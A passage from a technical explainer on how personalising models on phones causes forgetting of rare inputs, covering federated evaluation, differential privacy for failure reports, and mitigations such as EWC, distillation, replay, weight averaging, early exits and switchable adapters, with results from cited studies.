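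A server that collected the personalised models could test them on the source data, which has all the labelled rare examples it would need, but it could also use the weights to work out what users had typed. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) extracted Gboard's next-word model, trained it on text messages, and recovered most of the words by comparing the last layer before and after training. Training pushes the scores of typed words one way and the scores of other words the other way, so the direction of each change shows whether that word was typed. Adding noise to the weights gave little protection unless there was enough of it to degrade the model substantially.

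### What Apple's phones report

A safer approach is federated evaluation, which tests the model on the phone, as in Google's keyboard trial. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization* (Paulik, Seigel and colleagues, 2021) describes how Apple does this. Apps can store a random sample of the owner's interactions, delete them after a set number of days, and overwrite the oldest ones when the store is full. When the phone is idle and charging, it can download an evaluation task, run it on the stored examples and send back the scores.

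Only people who opt in take part. The stored examples stay on the phone, Apple removes identifiers such as IP addresses from the results, and users can inspect what their phone has sent. A report can include the number of stored examples and the error rates for a standard model and several modified versions.

Random sampling makes rare inputs harder to collect. If an app kept one interaction in ten, the 1.5 rare examples a month from the earlier calculation would fall to 0.15. Paulik and colleagues say results from a single device are usually too uncertain to be useful, so they look at totals over many devices.

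The main example is a speech recogniser that Apple personalised by adding words from sources such as the owner's contacts, without retraining a neural network. The phones had no reference transcripts, so Apple estimated the word error rate from a separate model's confidence in each recognised word. The table compares these estimates with the actual rate where Apple had human transcripts.

| Requests | Actual word error rate | Estimated word error rate |
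|---|---|---|
| 3,654 on a server, with human transcripts | 12.0% | 12.1% |
| 10,000 on phones | unknown | 14.4% |
| 100,000 on phones | unknown | 13.2% |
| 300,000 on phones | unknown | 13.1% |

The estimate stabilised only after about 100,000 requests, largely because the confidence scores are noisy. If the scores are equally noisy for a kind of request that makes up 1 in 1,000, a stable estimate for that kind would take about 100 million requests in total. Confidence scores may also become misleading on inputs the model has forgotten, a weakness of many checks that work without labels.

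An evaluation task can use descriptions stored with the examples to select some of them, such as dictation but not requests to the assistant. It could select calls to poison control only if somebody had recorded that category, so the developer must decide which rare inputs matter before looking for losses on them.

Apple could also check the results against human transcripts of a sample of requests, because a server combined the phone's transcript with one from a general recogniser. For 2,347 requests, the combination changed the transcript but added no personal vocabulary. The word error rate on these was 14.4%, against 14.6% for the server alone, so on average personalisation did not harm the recognition of general vocabulary for these requests. But the server's recogniser was still generic and could make up for the phone's mistakes. A phone working alone would not have that backup.

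Apple keeps individual results in a database, whereas Google's system, which Bonawitz and colleagues describe, saves only summaries of results from a group of phones, such as the mean and approximate percentiles. A low percentile could show that some phones had become worse overall, but not on which inputs.

### Hiding each answer in noise

Even a yes-or-no answer can be sensitive. If a developer asked whether a phone had recently failed to transcribe a call to poison control, a "yes" would reveal that somebody had tried to make one. Randomised response protects the user by having the phone sometimes give the wrong answer.

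The strength of the protection depends on a number called epsilon (ε). As Feldman, McMillan and colleagues (2025), in *Local Pan-Privacy for Federated Analytics*, define it, the phone gives its true answer with this probability:

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

At ε = 1, the phone sends the true answer 73.1% of the time and the opposite answer 26.9%. A phone that had the failure is therefore 2.72 times as likely to send "yes" as one that did not. This is an example of differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of a result. In its basic form, one person's data can make a result at most e^ε times as likely, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection.

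If 100,000 phones each sent one such answer and none had the failure, about 26,894 would still answer "yes". If 100 had it, the expected number would rise by 46. The number of "yes" answers varies by chance with a standard deviation of 140, so the developer could not notice the difference.

To estimate the number of affected phones, the developer subtracts the 26,894 expected false answers and divides by 0.462, the difference between the two probabilities. Dividing also increases the noise, to a standard deviation of about 303 phones. To be detectable under the same 5% and 80% standard as before, the failure would have to affect about 750 of the 100,000 phones. Detecting a failure on 1 in 1,000 phones would require a fleet of nearly six million, because the number of affected phones grows in proportion to the fleet while the noise grows with its square root.

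Asking about more kinds of input makes a loss harder to detect. If the developer divides the 100,000 phones among ten questions, each count covers 10,000 phones. A failure that affects 1 in 1,000 phones then affects 10 of them, while the noise in the count has a standard deviation of 96.

The phone also has to keep a record of the failure until it sends its report. Feldman and colleagues at Apple wanted to protect such a record from someone who repeatedly inspects a shared device. They proved that if noise is the only protection, the error in the count also grows with the square root of the number of times the device updates the record. Encrypting the record on the device and storing the key elsewhere avoids this extra error.

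### Adding the noise to the total

If the server adds up the true answers, it can add noise once, to the total. The noise then has to hide only one phone's contribution, which changes the count by at most 1, however many phones take part. The table compares the two approaches for one question sent to 100,000 phones. The last row uses Laplace noise, a common choice, with a standard deviation of √2 / ε.

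| Where the noise goes | ε | Phones that give a false answer | Standard deviation of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| On each phone | 1 | 26.9% | 303 |
| On each phone | 4 | 1.8% | 44 |
| On each phone | 10 | 0.005% | 2 |
| On the total | 1 | none | 1.4 |

If noise is added to the total, a failure on 100 phones would be clearly visible. If noise is added to each phone's answer instead, it can be almost as small at ε = 10, but each phone then sends its true answer about 99.995% of the time and has very little protection from a server that inspects individual answers.

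Adding noise to the total requires a way to stop the server from reading individual answers. One method is secure aggregation, in which phones encrypt their messages so that the server can decrypt only the sum. In Google's 2019 system, this took four rounds of messages and worked only for groups of hundreds of phones, whose sums the server could then add together. Secure aggregation doesn't add noise by itself, and an exact sum can still reveal a person's answer, for example if everyone in a group had the failure.

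Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, describe a newer Google design in which each phone sends a single message. It combines secure aggregation and noise with a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a server's processor that even the operator should be unable to see inside. Google is using it with SafetyCore, an Android service that helps detect unwanted content, so that developers can measure how often its classifiers are right across many phones without seeing the content. This is close to what a developer would need to monitor forgetting, but Gascón and Raykova do not discuss models trained on one user's data.

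The noise on the total grows with the number of counts each phone can contribute to. If a phone may report failures on up to ten kinds of input, the standard deviation of each count rises from 1.4 to 14. A lower limit reduces the noise but leaves some failures unreported. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's system can choose the limit automatically by estimating the 83rd percentile of what users contribute, so the heaviest contributors lose some of their reports.

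### Rare inputs that nobody listed

So far, we have assumed that the developer knows which categories of input to ask about. Discovering unknown categories is harder, because just publishing a category's name can reveal that somebody used it. A private system therefore leaves out any name whose noisy count falls below a threshold.

For example, suppose each phone reports at most one name, ε is 1, and the chance of publishing a name that only one phone reported must be no more than one in a million. With Laplace noise, the threshold is about 14 phones. Apple's threshold is much higher when it uses randomised answers from phones to find popular requests for Genmoji, its custom emoji. It sets the noise so that hundreds of people must use a term before Apple can discover it, and presents this as a guarantee that it will not discover rare prompts. *AlignDP* (2025), a privacy method for language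 model logs, similarly marks events below a chosen frequency as rare and reports only bounds on how often they occur.

Adding noise to the total instead of on each phone helps here too. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) reports that Google's earlier method of finding new Gboard words, which added noise on each phone, took weeks and often failed in languages with few users. The newer system adds noise after aggregation in a trusted execution environment. It found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days, though these were still words that many people typed. A review, *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), warns that privacy noise and limits on contributions may make results worst for rare populations, and recommends publishing accuracy for each subgroup alongside the privacy settings.

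A language model could find rare inputs without anyone labelling them on the phone. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, describe a system like this in Google's Recorder app. Phones whose owners have agreed upload some of their transcripts in encrypted form. A language model in a trusted execution environment sorts the transcripts by topic, and Google sees only the noisy totals. The developer can change the question later by changing the model's instructions. The model can also rate the output of features on the phone, such as summaries, and these ratings would substitute for missing labels.

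According to Google's slides published by the computing association USENIX (2026), this system processes up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch. A batch that size would contain about 100 examples of an input type that makes up 1 in 1,000. That is enough to detect the fall from 64.3% to 32.6%, but not a 10-point fall, which takes 146 examples to detect even with perfect labels.

The sorting would have to be very accurate. Suppose the language model finds all 100 rare examples but also puts 1% of the other 99,900 inputs into the same category. The category then contains 999 common inputs and 100 rare ones. A 31.7-point fall on the rare inputs lowers the category's accuracy by only 2.9 points. If personalisation has also improved accuracy on the common inputs by more than 3.2 points, the category's accuracy rises overall.

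## Which training methods limit the loss, and what do they cost on a phone?

Developers have four main ways to limit forgetting. They can penalise changes to important weights, penalise changes to the model's outputs, replay old examples alongside the new ones, or average the old and new weights after training. In tests on personalised speech recognisers, the two penalties prevented between a fifth and two-fifths of the added errors on other people's speech. Replay and averaging have done better, but mostly in experiments with new categories, subjects or languages, not with one person's data.

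### Penalties on weight changes

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes it costly to change the weights that matter most to the model's old abilities. The phone minimises:

loss on the user's data + (λ / 2) × Σ F × (new weight − shipped weight)²

The sum runs over all the weights. Each weight has its own Fisher information, F, which measures how much the model's predictions on the source data depend on that weight. The constant λ sets the strength of the whole penalty.

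To estimate F, the developer runs the global model on source data, takes the gradient of the loss for each example, squares every entry and adds up each weight's squares across the examples. The developer can do this on a server before release, so the phone needs only the resulting number for each weight. The source data makes some values of each weight more plausible than others, and EWC represents this as a bell curve around the shipped value, narrow where F is large and wide where F is small.

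*Personalization of End-to-end Speech Recognition On Mobile Devices For Named Entities* also tested EWC on its four speakers. The table gives average word error rates in percent.

| Training | Speaker's own recordings | Other people's voice searches |
|---|---|---|
| None (global model) | 48.2 | 7.3 |
| 15 passes without EWC | 32.0 | 11.4 |
| 10 passes with EWC | 32.7 | 8.8 |
| 15 passes with EWC | 28.7 | 9.7 |

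After fifteen passes, EWC prevented 1.7 points of the 4.1-point rise on voice searches. It also improved results for the speakers, apparently because it reduced overfitting, where a model learns quirks of a small training set that don't carry over to new recordings. Ten passes with EWC gave the speakers about the same results as fifteen without it, and worsened results on voice searches much less.

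EWC gives little protection to inputs that were uncommon in the source data, because the common ones dominate F. In the earlier two-weight example, the model ships with weights (1, 1). It has to learn the answer 4 for the common input (1, 1) and should keep answering 1 to the rare input (1, 0). F for each weight is proportional to the average square of the numbers that the weight multiplies. If the source data were 99% common inputs and 1% rare ones, F would be 1 for the first weight and 0.99 for the second, so the penalty would resist changes to both almost equally. With a small λ, training would end at about (2, 2), just as it does without EWC, and the answer to the rare input would still double.

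A fuller version of EWC that also recorded how pairs of weights act together would end at (1, 3) and leave the rare answer unchanged. But it would need a number for every pair, which is several quadrillion numbers for a recogniser with 117 million weights.

### Penalties on output changes

Distillation compares the personalised model's output with the global model's output on the same input. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

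KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the global and personalised models, respectively, give to an answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The result is zero if the two models agree exactly. During training, the phone multiplies this result by a constant and adds it to the ordinary loss. This method needs no source data, because the phone can compare the models on the user's own inputs.

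Phan, Mikkelsen and colleagues (2020), in *Personalized Automatic Sleep Staging with Single-Night Data*, used a KL penalty to personalise a network that identifies sleep stages from brain recordings. The global model had trained on 200 people. For each of 75 others, they fine-tuned it on one night, which experts had labelled, and tested it on the next. Their loss was:

(1 − α) × loss on the expert labels + α × KL

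This is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the expert's label and the global model's prediction. Suppose α is 0.4, the expert labels a 30-second stretch as REM sleep, and the global model gives REM a probability of 30%. The training target for REM is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 72%.

| | Accuracy (%) | Average sensitivity across stages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Global model | 75.1 | 69.7 |
| Fine-tuning without the penalty | 77.4 | 69.6 |
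| With the penalty, α = 0.4 | 79.6 | 71.8 |
| With the penalty, α = 0.8 | 77.0 | 70.2 |

Without the penalty, accuracy rose by more than two points while average sensitivity stayed flat, so the model must have got worse at recognising some stages, probably less common ones. The penalty raised both scores. It also removed the need to stop training at the right moment, which was useful because Phan and colleagues found that held-out data from the first night was too similar to the training data to reveal overfitting.

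The study tested each model only on the person it was trained for, so it does not show how well the penalty preserves accuracy on other people. The recordings also came from a different electrode position than the source data, and part of the gain may come from adapting to that position. *Salvaging Federated Learning by Local Adaptation* (2020) applied both EWC and distillation to personal copies of a shared model, likewise mainly to reduce overfitting.

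Diwan and colleagues personalised speech recognisers to individual audiobook readers and tested whether distillation preserved accuracy on other people's speech. In one recogniser, ten hours of personal training had raised the word error rate on the harder general recordings from 11.3% to 23.4%. Distillation lowered it to 19.7% without worsening results for the reader. In another recogniser, they tried increasingly strong penalties. Even the strongest left the error rate at 20.2%, compared with 14.4% for the global model, and by then results for the reader had begun to worsen.

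The penalty probably fell short because the phone measures it only on the reader's own speech. It limits changes to the model's output on that speech, but the model can still start transcribing other voices differently.

### Replay of stored examples

Replay mixes stored old examples with the user's new ones in each training step, so the training loss rises if the model gets the old ones wrong.

In *Online Continual Learning for Embedded Devices*, Hayes and Kanan (2022) compared replay with other methods on five small image networks. They trained classifiers on photographs of 365 categories of scene, one category at a time. Earlier categories never came back, which makes this a much harsher test than most personalisation. Fine-tuning scored 2.9% across all the categories. Replay scored 20.7% with two stored examples per category and 32.3% with twenty. When the photographs arrived in random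 order, fine-tuning scored 44.0%.

A simpler method did slightly better than replay on the ordered photographs, at 33.9%. Like the feature check by Mai and colleagues, it picks the category whose average features are closest to the image's. Learning one category doesn't change the averages for the others, so the order of the training data makes no difference. The method also lost less accuracy when some categories had as few as five training images and others had nearly five thousand. Its score fell by 3.1 points, while replay's combined score over both orders fell by 7.0. But all these methods kept the backbone frozen, so they cannot adapt the features to the user.

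Storing photographs or recordings takes space, and later training has to run each one through the whole network again. Latent replay avoids much of this by storing activations, the numbers that an intermediate layer passes on. Pellegrini, Lomonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning at the Edge*, built it into an Android app that recognises household and office objects. The app works as follows:

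1. It comes with a store of 500 sets of activations, initially from examples of its ten original categories.
2. The user films an object for 20 seconds, which gives 100 new images.
3. While the user is filming, the app runs the images through the network as far as the storage layer.
4. It mixes the new activations with the stored ones and trains only the layers after that point.

The training method AR1* also penalises changes to critical weights. Pellegrini and colleagues tested it over 225 training sessions with objects from five new categories. The original ten categories never appeared in the new videos, as might happen with one person's data.

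| Where replay starts | Accuracy on original categories | Accuracy on new categories | Training time for 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-to-last layer | 97.5% | 65.3% | 0.18 seconds |
| An earlier layer | 97.2% | 73.4% | 167 seconds |
| The image itself | 93.6% | 79.1% | 500 seconds |

Storing activations from the next-to-last layer takes less than 2 megabytes. This version kept the old categories best but learned the new ones least well. The version in the second row seems the best compromise, and nearly three minutes of training is no problem for a phone charging overnight.

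The contents of the store matter as much as its size. A simpler replay method in the same experiment replaced ten random examples after each session, and the model's accuracy on the original categories fell steadily. After 225 sessions, only about five of the original 500 examples would be left. The seizure detector that Shahbazinia and colleagues personalised had a similar problem when it chose recordings at random.

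Stored activations also go out of date if the layers that produced them keep changing. *Latent Replay for Real-Time Continual Learning* (2019) calls this an "aging effect" and suggests replacing the store with a model that generates activations on demand.

### Replay with generated text

A language model can write its own replay data. Marek and colleagues freeze a copy of the model before training and have it write text from nothing but a start marker. Then they minimise:

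loss on the new data + λ × KL on the generated text

The KL term compares the frozen model's next-token predictions with those of the model being trained. Unlike the distillation penalties above, it covers text outside the new data.

The first experiment used a model with 205 million weights, trained first on general educational web pages and then on mathematics. Replaying self-generated text reduced forgetting about as much as replaying the real source data. A LoRA adapter without replay learned less and forgot more. The result also held for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a ready-made chat model, when it was trained to write code for designing computer chips. Its source data is not public, so this experiment compared self-generated text with another model's public training data. With the KL penalty, both kinds of text almost eliminated the loss on three tests of science and general knowledge.

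When Marek and colleagues trained the chat model to predict the other model's text in the ordinary way, it forgot more than it did with no replay. They suspect this is because the model was learning another new kind of data. The KL penalty, by contrast, only discourages changes to existing predictions, so the text doesn't have to come from the model's own past.

These results may not carry over to phones. Text that a model generates from only a start marker resembles web pages, papers and code, and may contain few requests to an assistant. The three tests also used multiple-choice questions, on which fine-tuned models tend to lose less performance than on written answers. If a compact model has no spare capacity, replay cannot add any.

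A speech recogniser cannot produce replay data this way because it outputs text, not audio. It would need stored recordings or a separate speech synthesiser.

### Averaging the old and new weights

The simplest method lets the phone fine-tune as usual and then moves every weight part of the way back:

final weight = (1 − η) × old weight + η × new weight

With η at 0.5, each final weight is halfway between its old and new values. Vander Eeckt and Van hamme (2022), in *Weight Averaging*, tested this on an American English speech recogniser. In one experiment it learned five more English dialects in sequence, and in a second it learned Dutch, Swedish, Polish and Russian. The table shows its word error rate (%) on American English afterwards.

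| Method | After five more dialects | After four more languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 19.4 | 59.4 |
| Distillation on the new data | 19.0 | 54.4 |
| Replay of 500 recordings | 18.4 | 36.8 |
| Replay of 2,000 recordings | 18.1 | 31.0 |
| Averaging, η = 0.5 | 17.5 | 28.1 |
| Averaging, every model counts equally | 17.2 | 21.2 |

Averaging outperformed replay without storing any recordings. In the last row, η shrinks with each task so that the original model and all later ones influence the result equally. This preserved American English best but slowed new learning. The error rate on Russian, the last language, was 15.5%, compared with 11.0% for fine-tuning. On Irish English, the last dialect, averaging did better than fine-tuning, with an error rate of 10.4% compared with 11.4%.

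These results are promising for phones, but even the smallest dialect had about 7,000 recordings, far more than most users would supply. Weighting all the models equally also wouldn't suit a phone that trains every month. After a year, the newest model would make up only one-thirteenth of the average, so the phone would adapt very slowly to a new job or a changed voice. The phone could instead average each new model with the shipped one, using a fixed η.

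### Inputs that no sample covers

The two-weight model shows how differently the four methods treat inputs outside their samples. Suppose the model should also keep answering 0 to the input (1, −1), which appears neither in the user's data nor in any store. The table shows each method's result when training runs to the end. EWC has a small λ here, and the data for its F is split equally between the first two inputs. Distillation uses an equal blend of the right answer and the old one.

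| Method | Final weights | Common input (right: 4) | Rare input (right: 1) | Unsampled input (right: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| EWC | (1.67, 2.33) | 4 | 1.67 | −0.67 |
| Distillation on the common input | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Replay of the rare input | (1, 3) | 4 | 1 | −2 |
| Averaging, η = 0.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |

Replay preserves the rare answer perfectly but does the most damage to the unsampled one, which fine-tuning happened to leave unchanged. Distillation halves the damage, but it also halves the learning. It can't distinguish (1, 3) from (2, 2), because both give the same answer to the common input. Averaging also reduces damage and learning equally in this model, although in the speech recognisers it reduced the damage by more than it reduced the learning.

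A real network has far more weights, so protecting one input doesn't necessarily harm another. Replay can also protect inputs that resemble the stored ones. In the experiment by Pellegrini and colleagues, replaying 500 stored examples preserved accuracy on other videos of the same ten categories. But that store held about 50 examples of each category, and a store of the same size could cover at most half of 1,000 categories.

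Generated text can also miss rare inputs. If a kind of text makes up 1 in 1,000 of the samples a model generates, a set of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none of it. Replay is therefore most useful for inputs that are rare for the user but common in the source data, such as photographs of steak on a vegetarian's phone. Inputs that are rare in both will mostly be missing from the replay data unless the developer adds them deliberately, which could mean storing "call poison control" in twenty different voices.

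EWC and averaging need no examples on the phone, and both keep the whole network closer to its original state. This should help many unsampled inputs a little. Neither method guarantees that the answer to a particular input will stay the same, because a small weight change can flip an answer with a narrow margin.

### What the methods cost

Memory figures in the table are for a recogniser with 117 million weights, stored at 32 bits each, except where stated.

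| Method | What the phone stores | Extra computation | Source data |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | F and the shipped weights, 468 MB each | A few operations per weight at each step | Needed once, on the server |
| Distillation on the user's data | The shipped weights, 468 MB, or their saved outputs | One run of the global model per example | Not needed |
| Replay of raw examples | The examples | Training on them | Needed for the store |
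| Latent replay | Under 2 MB for 500 images | Training on them in the later layers only | Needed for the store |
| Replay with generated text | The text, and the original model | Writing the text, training on it, and running the original model on it | Not needed |
| Averaging | The shipped weights, 468 MB | One calculation per weight after each round | Not needed |

These methods need a lot of memory for a phone and still leave some forgetting. Training all the weights already requires storing three extra numbers for each one, and EWC adds two more. Some replay methods store too much data to be practical. *A TinyML Platform for On-Device Continual Learning with Quantized Latent Replays* (2021) rejects one for small devices because its store grew to as many as 78,000 images.

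Much of the memory cost disappears if the phone trains only an adapter. It then has the original weights in memory anyway, and gets the global model's output by leaving the adapter out. Averaging becomes almost free too. For a layer that computes with W + BA, the average of the versions without and with the adapter is:

(1 − η) × W + η × (W + BA) = W + ηBA

So the phone only has to multiply the adapter's contribution by η, and it can try several values without training again.

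The same work on small devices also cut the memory for latent replay by more than a factor of four by storing the activations at lower precision. The same reduction would bring the Android app's replay store below half a megabyte. For text, five hundred passages of 1,000 tokens each take up only about 2 megabytes, and the developer can generate them once on a server and send the same set to every phone.

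If the phone saved the global model's outputs before training, it would not have to run that model again on every pass. This works well for a speech recogniser that chooses among 76 symbols at each step, but not for a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the saved outputs for a 1,000-token passage would take up 200 megabytes.

Time and battery are harder to save. Marek and colleagues usually make each replay batch a quarter the size of the main batch. If time and battery use grew in proportion to the amount of text, training on the 405-review history used by Geyko and colleagues would take about 2.2 hours instead of 1.74 and use 59% of a charge instead of 47%. Running the original model on the replay text would increase both.

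## Does keeping the original network on the device solve the problem?

Keeping the original network on the device solves only part of the problem. If a phone never changes the original weights, training cannot erase anything in them, and the phone can always go back to the shipped model. But it then has two possible answers to every input, one personalised and one original, and has to select one. A rare input is protected from forgetting only if the phone uses the original answer.

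### Early exits along a frozen network

Leontiadis and colleagues built a system of this kind, PersEPhonEE, for image classifiers. They attached six small classifiers, called early exits, at evenly spaced points along the ResNet-50 network and kept its original final classifier. The developer trains the exits on general data before release, and training on the phone changes only the exits. Freezing the rest of the network can limit how well the system adapts to the user, but training takes much less computation.

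The phone classifies a new photograph as follows:

1. It runs the network as far as the first exit, which gives each category a probability.
2. If the highest probability is above a threshold, such as 80%, the phone returns that answer and skips the rest of the network.
3. Otherwise it continues to the next exit and checks again.
4. If no exit passes the threshold, the original final classifier gives the answer.

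Easy photographs therefore take less time. A photograph unlike the user's usual ones should fail to reach the threshold and continue to the original classifier, which is how the design is meant to limit forgetting.

Leontiadis and colleagues tested this by simulating users who photographed some of ImageNet's 1,000 categories much more often than others. The original classifier was right on 74.96% of a user's images. Before personalisation, accuracy ranged from 16% at the first exit to 74.95% at the last. After training on the user's labelled images, the second exit matched the original classifier and the last reached 90.9%. In a separate handwriting test, the first exit was at least 90% accurate for 75% of writers, compared with 60% for the original final classifier.

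Training the third exit on 2,048 images took 1.7 hours on processors comparable to those of a 2021 flagship phone, and training all six took 6.8 hours. The system could also process 3.2 times as many images in the same time, but only at roughly the original accuracy. The user can choose a large gain in speed, a large gain in accuracy, or some of each. One exit scored 87.8% with 1.6 times less computation. Without labels, the exits learned from the original classifier's answers and could match its accuracy but not exceed it. The speed-up was then 2.2 times.

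All these accuracies are averages over the user's own mix of images. Leontiadis and colleagues give no separate figure for categories the user seldom photographs. They say the original classifier "partly" counteracts forgetting, and they leave studying how less frequent knowledge is forgotten to future work.

### Wrong answers that leave early

After each round of training, the phone sets the threshold to the lowest value that keeps accuracy on a sample of the user's images within a set tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is one percentage point, and one kind of photograph makes up 1 in 1,000 images. Even if every photograph of that kind exited early with the wrong answer, accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 points, so the threshold would not change.

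The phone runs the original classifier only when the exits have low confidence, but an exit may have high confidence even when the input belongs to a category absent from its training data. Mai and colleagues found that training on a user's data lowers the scores of absent categories. Since the probabilities must add up to 100%, the categories that are present get a larger share. A vegetarian's phone might label a steak as grilled aubergine with 90% probability, and so never run the original classifier, which might have recognised the steak.

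Exits can be confidently wrong even without personalisation. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) examines BERT-large, a text classifier, on a task with two possible answers. For about 12% of examples, the exit at the fourth layer gave the wrong answer a probability above 70%. A deeper exit doesn't necessarily help. *Towards an Optimal Control Foundation of Early Exits* (2026) describes an image classifier with an exit after every block of layers, in which confidence in wrong answers grew with depth.

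A higher threshold would send more photographs to the original classifier. But on this user's usual photographs, the original is 16 points less accurate than the best exit, and using it more often would make classification slower.

As a second safeguard, PersEPhonEE also runs the original classifier in the background on a random share of inputs and calculates each exit's loss. If an exit's average loss is consistently higher than before, the phone raises the threshold and schedules more training. The share of inputs checked can vary with the phone's workload and battery level.

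If the phone compared 5% of inputs, an input that occurs once in 1,000 would be compared about once in 20,000 inputs, or once every 400 days at 50 inputs a day. The phone would make about 75 comparisons a month. If the exit is 90.9% accurate and the classifier is 74.96% accurate, the exit must be right and the classifier wrong on at least 16% of images. That would be about 12 disagreements a month, and one misclassified steak would be hard to notice among them. The comparison is better suited to detecting a large change, such as a move abroad, after which many photographs look different at once.

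Still, a phone can compare the two classifiers without labels or source data, but only if it has kept its original weights. If it gave up the speed-up, it could compare them on every input and find every disagreement, but it would then have to work out which answer was right.

### Blending two classifiers for each input

Jiang and Lin let the phone combine the two answers. Their method, FedTHE, uses one frozen backbone with a global classifier and a personal classifier on top. For each image and category, it computes:

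score = e × global score + (1 − e) × personal score

The blend weight e ranges from 0 (personal classifier only) to 1 (global classifier only). The phone starts at 0.5 and adjusts e in 20 small steps for each new image. The image has no label, so the phone uses two other signals to guide the adjustment.

The first is confidence. The phone looks for a blend whose probabilities have low entropy, meaning they are concentrated on a few categories. This can favour a personal classifier that is confidently wrong.

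The other signal is whether the image resembles the user's data. The phone stores the average features of the user's training images and the average across all clients, which it receives with the global model. It then tries to minimise:

e × distance to the global average + (1 − e) × distance to the user's average

If the distances are 3 and 5, the sum is 5 − 2e, which is smallest when e is 1, so this signal favours the global classifier. The method relies more on confidence when the two classifiers give similar probabilities and more on distance when they disagree.

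The table shows percentage accuracy in the very uneven setting of Jiang and Lin's benchmark. The third column averages the benchmark's four separate tests (own, corrupted, new and other clients' images), and the last column is for images from all four tests arriving in random order.

| Method | Own images | Other clients' images | Average of four separate tests | All four mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
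| Global model | 64.3 | 64.3 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.8 | 32.6 | 70.6 | 70.6 |
| Blend by confidence only | 71.4 | 49.6 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| Blend by distance only | 87.4 | 63.4 | 76.0 | 68.0 |
| Full method | 89.6 | 57.1 | 77.3 | 72.1 |
| Full method, without image history | 87.1 | 50.5 | 73.1 | 71.9 |

The full method raised accuracy on other clients' images from 32.6% to 57.1%, and further adjusting the network on each test image raised it to 58.3%. The global model's accuracy was 64.3%. On the client's own images, the full method was also slightly more accurate than fine-tuning.

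These results are probably too optimistic for rare inputs because of how the method measures distance. A single image's features are noisy, so the phone uses a running average in which the new image counts for 10% and earlier images for 90%. In the test on other clients' images, most images come from categories that are rare or absent in the user's data, so the average soon moves away from the user's usual data and the global classifier gets more weight. On a real phone, a rare photograph arrives among familiar ones, which keep the average close to the usual data, so the global classifier gets little extra weight.

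The mixed test supports this explanation. Mixing the images didn't change the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning, but it lowered the full method's accuracy by 5 points and the distance-only version's by 8. If the full method's entire shortfall came from other clients' images, its accuracy on them would be about 36%. Without the history of earlier images, the method did worse than the full version on the separate tests but almost as well on the mixture.

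Other results favour the method. When Jiang and Lin used 100 clients instead of 20, mixing the images lowered the full method's accuracy by less than a point. On clients' own images, the method also gave the global classifier more weight for a small number of images from uncommon categories, though they don't report its accuracy on those images.

The amount of training data may matter more. When Jiang and Lin cut each client's training data by a quarter, accuracy on other clients' images was still 54.1%, but it fell to 26.0% when they halved the data. The global model also had less data in these runs, so the blend may not explain the whole drop. A phone could start from a global model trained on plenty of data but might still have few images from its owner.

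### Adapters with an off switch

A phone that stores all its personalisation in an adapter can restore the original model by multiplying the adapter's contribution by zero. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Sketchpad*, used this switch for a small model with an adapter for long arithmetic. With the adapter off, the model's outputs matched the original's bit for bit. An earlier adapter without the switch lowered instruction-following accuracy by 16.4 points, even though it barely changed how well the model predicted ordinary text.

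In this system, the surrounding program turns the adapter on for arithmetic and off for everything else. A phone could similarly turn a personal adapter on for suggested replies and off for translation. This would fully protect translation from what the model learned about the user's replies. Switching by task wouldn't help with an unusual reply, or with "call poison control", which reaches the same speech recogniser as requests for timers. The phone would have to switch the adapter on or off before recognising what the speaker had said.

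Letting the model choose the path also has drawbacks. Mohsenvand trained another adapter so that the model could use the arithmetic system during a conversation. Scores on instruction following and general knowledge stayed within 2 points of the original model's, but the score on new grade-school word problems fell by 5.8 points. An adapter that helps choose the path has to be active during ordinary conversation, so it can worsen the model's performance there.

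A device can also choose among several adapters by similarity. *Task-Centric Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a system that groups training data by task, trains an adapter for each group and sends each new input to the adapter whose group is closest. The system can search either the client's own groups or those of all clients. Searching only the client's own groups is more accurate for familiar tasks because there are fewer groups to confuse, but searching all groups works better for new tasks because another client may already have a suitable adapter.

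If the phone searches only its owner's groups, it sends an unfamiliar request to one of the owner's adapters, however poor the match. A developer could add the unmodified model as an option for requests that are far from every group, but would have to choose the distance threshold. The owner's data contains few examples that could help with that choice.

### Restoring general abilities with a side network

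HyperRepair, the October 2026 system by Tang and colleagues, approaches the problem from the other direction. The fine-tuned model answers by default, and a small side network corrects its output on general requests. The side network reads the model's intermediate results at six layers and adds its correction just before the model chooses the next token:

corrected result = fine-tuned result + gate × correction

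The gate is a number between 0 and 1, calculated from the prompt. During training, its target is 1 for general prompts and 0 for prompts from the fine-tuning task. Values below 0.1 are set to 0, which makes the output identical to the fine-tuned model's.

A phone would not have to train the side network, because a hypernetwork generates it from a comparison of the fine-tuned and original models' internal results on 150 general prompts. Generating it takes less than a minute on a data-centre graphics processor. The side network adds only about 0.13% to the model's weights, but it has to run for every token.

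Tang and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on models fine-tuned for nine tasks and tested it on models fine-tuned for three others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average score on 15 general tests was 63.3% originally, 54.0% after fine-tuning and 61.2% after the repair. Across this model and Llama-3.1-8B, the repaired models kept 93.4% of the original models' general score and 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' task score. When the gate stayed fully open, general scores rose but task scores fell.

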